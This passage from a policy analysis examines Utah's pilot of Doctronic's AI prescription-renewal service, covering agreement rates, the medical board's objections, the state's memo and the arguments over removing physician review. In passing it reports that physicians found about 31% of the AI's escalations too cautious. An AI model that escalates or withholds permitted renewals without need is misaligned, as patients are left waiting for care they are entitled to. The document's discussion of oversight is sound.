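A data sheet covers the first five months, all in phase one. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI passed the remaining 28% of requests to a physician without recommending renewal, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations too cautious.

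Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on an economics blog, cites the 97% figure and calls the review "very reasonable". That figure is higher than the 91% because a second physician looked only at cases where the first had objected, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also have sent some of the approved renewals to a second physician. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review.

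About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians as a minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the system's safeguards greatly reduced the danger to typical users. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

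Doctronic was still in phase one in early November 2026, though the state's wider programme had grown by then. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on.

### Objections from physicians and the state's replies

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because the dose may need adjusting or a new drug may interact with the one being refilled.

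The state refused the next day, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a physician was reviewing every renewal. The physician's review is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it doesn't answer the board's worry about what comes later. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. Federal regulators seem unlikely to settle the dispute, since the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

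Doctronic has also been criticized for not requiring the patient's medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, concedes that a pharmacy record shows what the patient collected but may not show a failing kidney or a specialist's decision to stop the drug, and that such information matters most in chronic illness, which the pilot treats. It still recommends only encouraging patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and asking those who decline for a reason. A strict requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

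Part of the memo's reasoning is weak. It cites physician review in phase one as a reason for not requiring the record, but the record becomes more important once that review ends. It also relies on the claim that the drug list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests, yet it proposes requiring recent laboratory results for apixaban, rivaroxaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, which are all on the list.

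The memo's proposals for individual drugs are more careful. It would remove flecainide. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned procedures, and a physician would take over the case if the patient answered "yes" to any of them. Patients on these drugs would also see a physician after about 90 days. If the state adopts these rules, the scope of practice will be much better than the version it signed.

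### The case for removing prior review

Doctronic's main argument is about delay, and it cites average waits of about 26 days for new-patient appointments in large US cities. People who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need, and the state's memo cites an estimate linking failure to take medicines as prescribed to around 125,000 US deaths a year. Medical Economics (2026) quotes the company's view that renewing a blood pressure drug after two years without changes takes little clinical judgement.

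These figures support offering renewals online, which Doctronic already does with a physician checking them. Removing the check would save only the time between the AI's decision and the physician's, not 26 days. It could also prevent only a small share of the deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions, and he counted people who can't afford the drug in that 30%. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's permission.

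Supporters have a better argument, which is that if a physician must check every renewal, the service needs more physicians as it grows, and those physicians can't spend that time on sicker patients. Whether the checks justify the time depends on what they find. For every 1,000 renewals the AI recommended in phase one, the first physician would have questioned about 90, and a second physician would have approved about 60 of those. So perhaps two-thirds of the interventions delayed a renewal that another doctor considered fine.

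That still leaves 30 in 1,000 cases that neither physician was ready to approve. Some of those patients may have needed only one more question, and the published figures don't show how many would have been harmed. A second doctor's approval doesn't prove that the first was wrong to ask.

The comparison with ordinary care is more persuasive. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's memo describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little attention to recent tests or symptoms. An AI that asks every patient about side effects could be more thorough, so requiring that clinician's signature might add little except delay.

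However, the memo acknowledges that other settings have advantages, such as a pharmacist who knows the patient. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a critic who points out that Doctronic can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, but a pharmacist can. A tired clinician may also overlook one patient's kidney disease, while a faulty rule could cause the software to miss it in every patient who uses the service.

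Removing case-by-case approval contradicts the principle that a clinician makes the final decision, however much time it frees for other work. The AI takes over part of the family doctor's job when a patient has one, but for a patient with no doctor, it may not replace anyone. A rule meant to protect the patient's relationship with a clinician does little for such a patient.

### The case for keeping it

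Phase one is too small to rule out rare harms. If physicians found no serious errors among 250 patients with one renewal each, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If they also found none among the next 1,000, it could still be as high as 0.24%, or 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals.

Phase three would be slow to find serious errors. If the service handles 10,000 renewals a month and ten are seriously wrong, a random 5% sample has about a 60% chance of missing all ten, and a 10% sample about a 35% chance. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that human review in such pilots becomes episodic instead of continuous.

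Defenders could reply that no trial can exclude every rare harm, and that the drug list and escalation rules already remove many risky cases. New doctors also start practising alone without statistical proof that they rarely make serious mistakes. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts quoted in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) don't oppose AI prescribing, but want it to meet standards similar to the years of testing and training doctors go through.

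Utah could learn how often the AI is wrong without removing prior physician review. The AI makes its recommendation before the physician looks, so the state could collect 3,000 supervised cases and count the errors without letting any patient depend on the AI alone. The state argues in its memo that the pilot needs to continue to produce evidence about real patients, but it would need to remove the review only to measure the time saved and whether patients then take their drugs more reliably.

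The American College of Physicians (2026) told the medical board that agreement rates between physicians and the AI don't by themselves show that the tool is safe for independent use. Both may make the same mistake because they lack the same blood test result. Following up with patients and checking a sample of cases against full medical records would reveal some of these errors.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't worked out whether the company behind an AI is responsible in the way a prescribing doctor is. Doctronic has a malpractice insurance policy for its AI, but the state's memo found that the company's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap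 for renewals in the pilot. These changes would help injured patients but wouldn't make errors easier to notice.

The College opposes autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair, and it wants AI to support clinicians' decisions, not replace them. Keeping prior review formally satisfies that principle, but whether it does so in practice depends on how closely physicians check the recommendations, and the College warns about automation bias. Doctronic's physicians questioned 9% of the recommendations, so they weren't approving everything automatically.

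As a compromise, the AI could release a week's supply immediately and hold the rest until a physician has reviewed the case. The patient wouldn't run out, and the physician could still prevent much of the harm from a bad renewal. However, the patient would have to make a second trip to the pharmacy, which is a burden in rural Utah. This approach also wouldn't suit a drug like flecainide, because even a few days of it could be dangerous for a patient who had recently developed heart disease.
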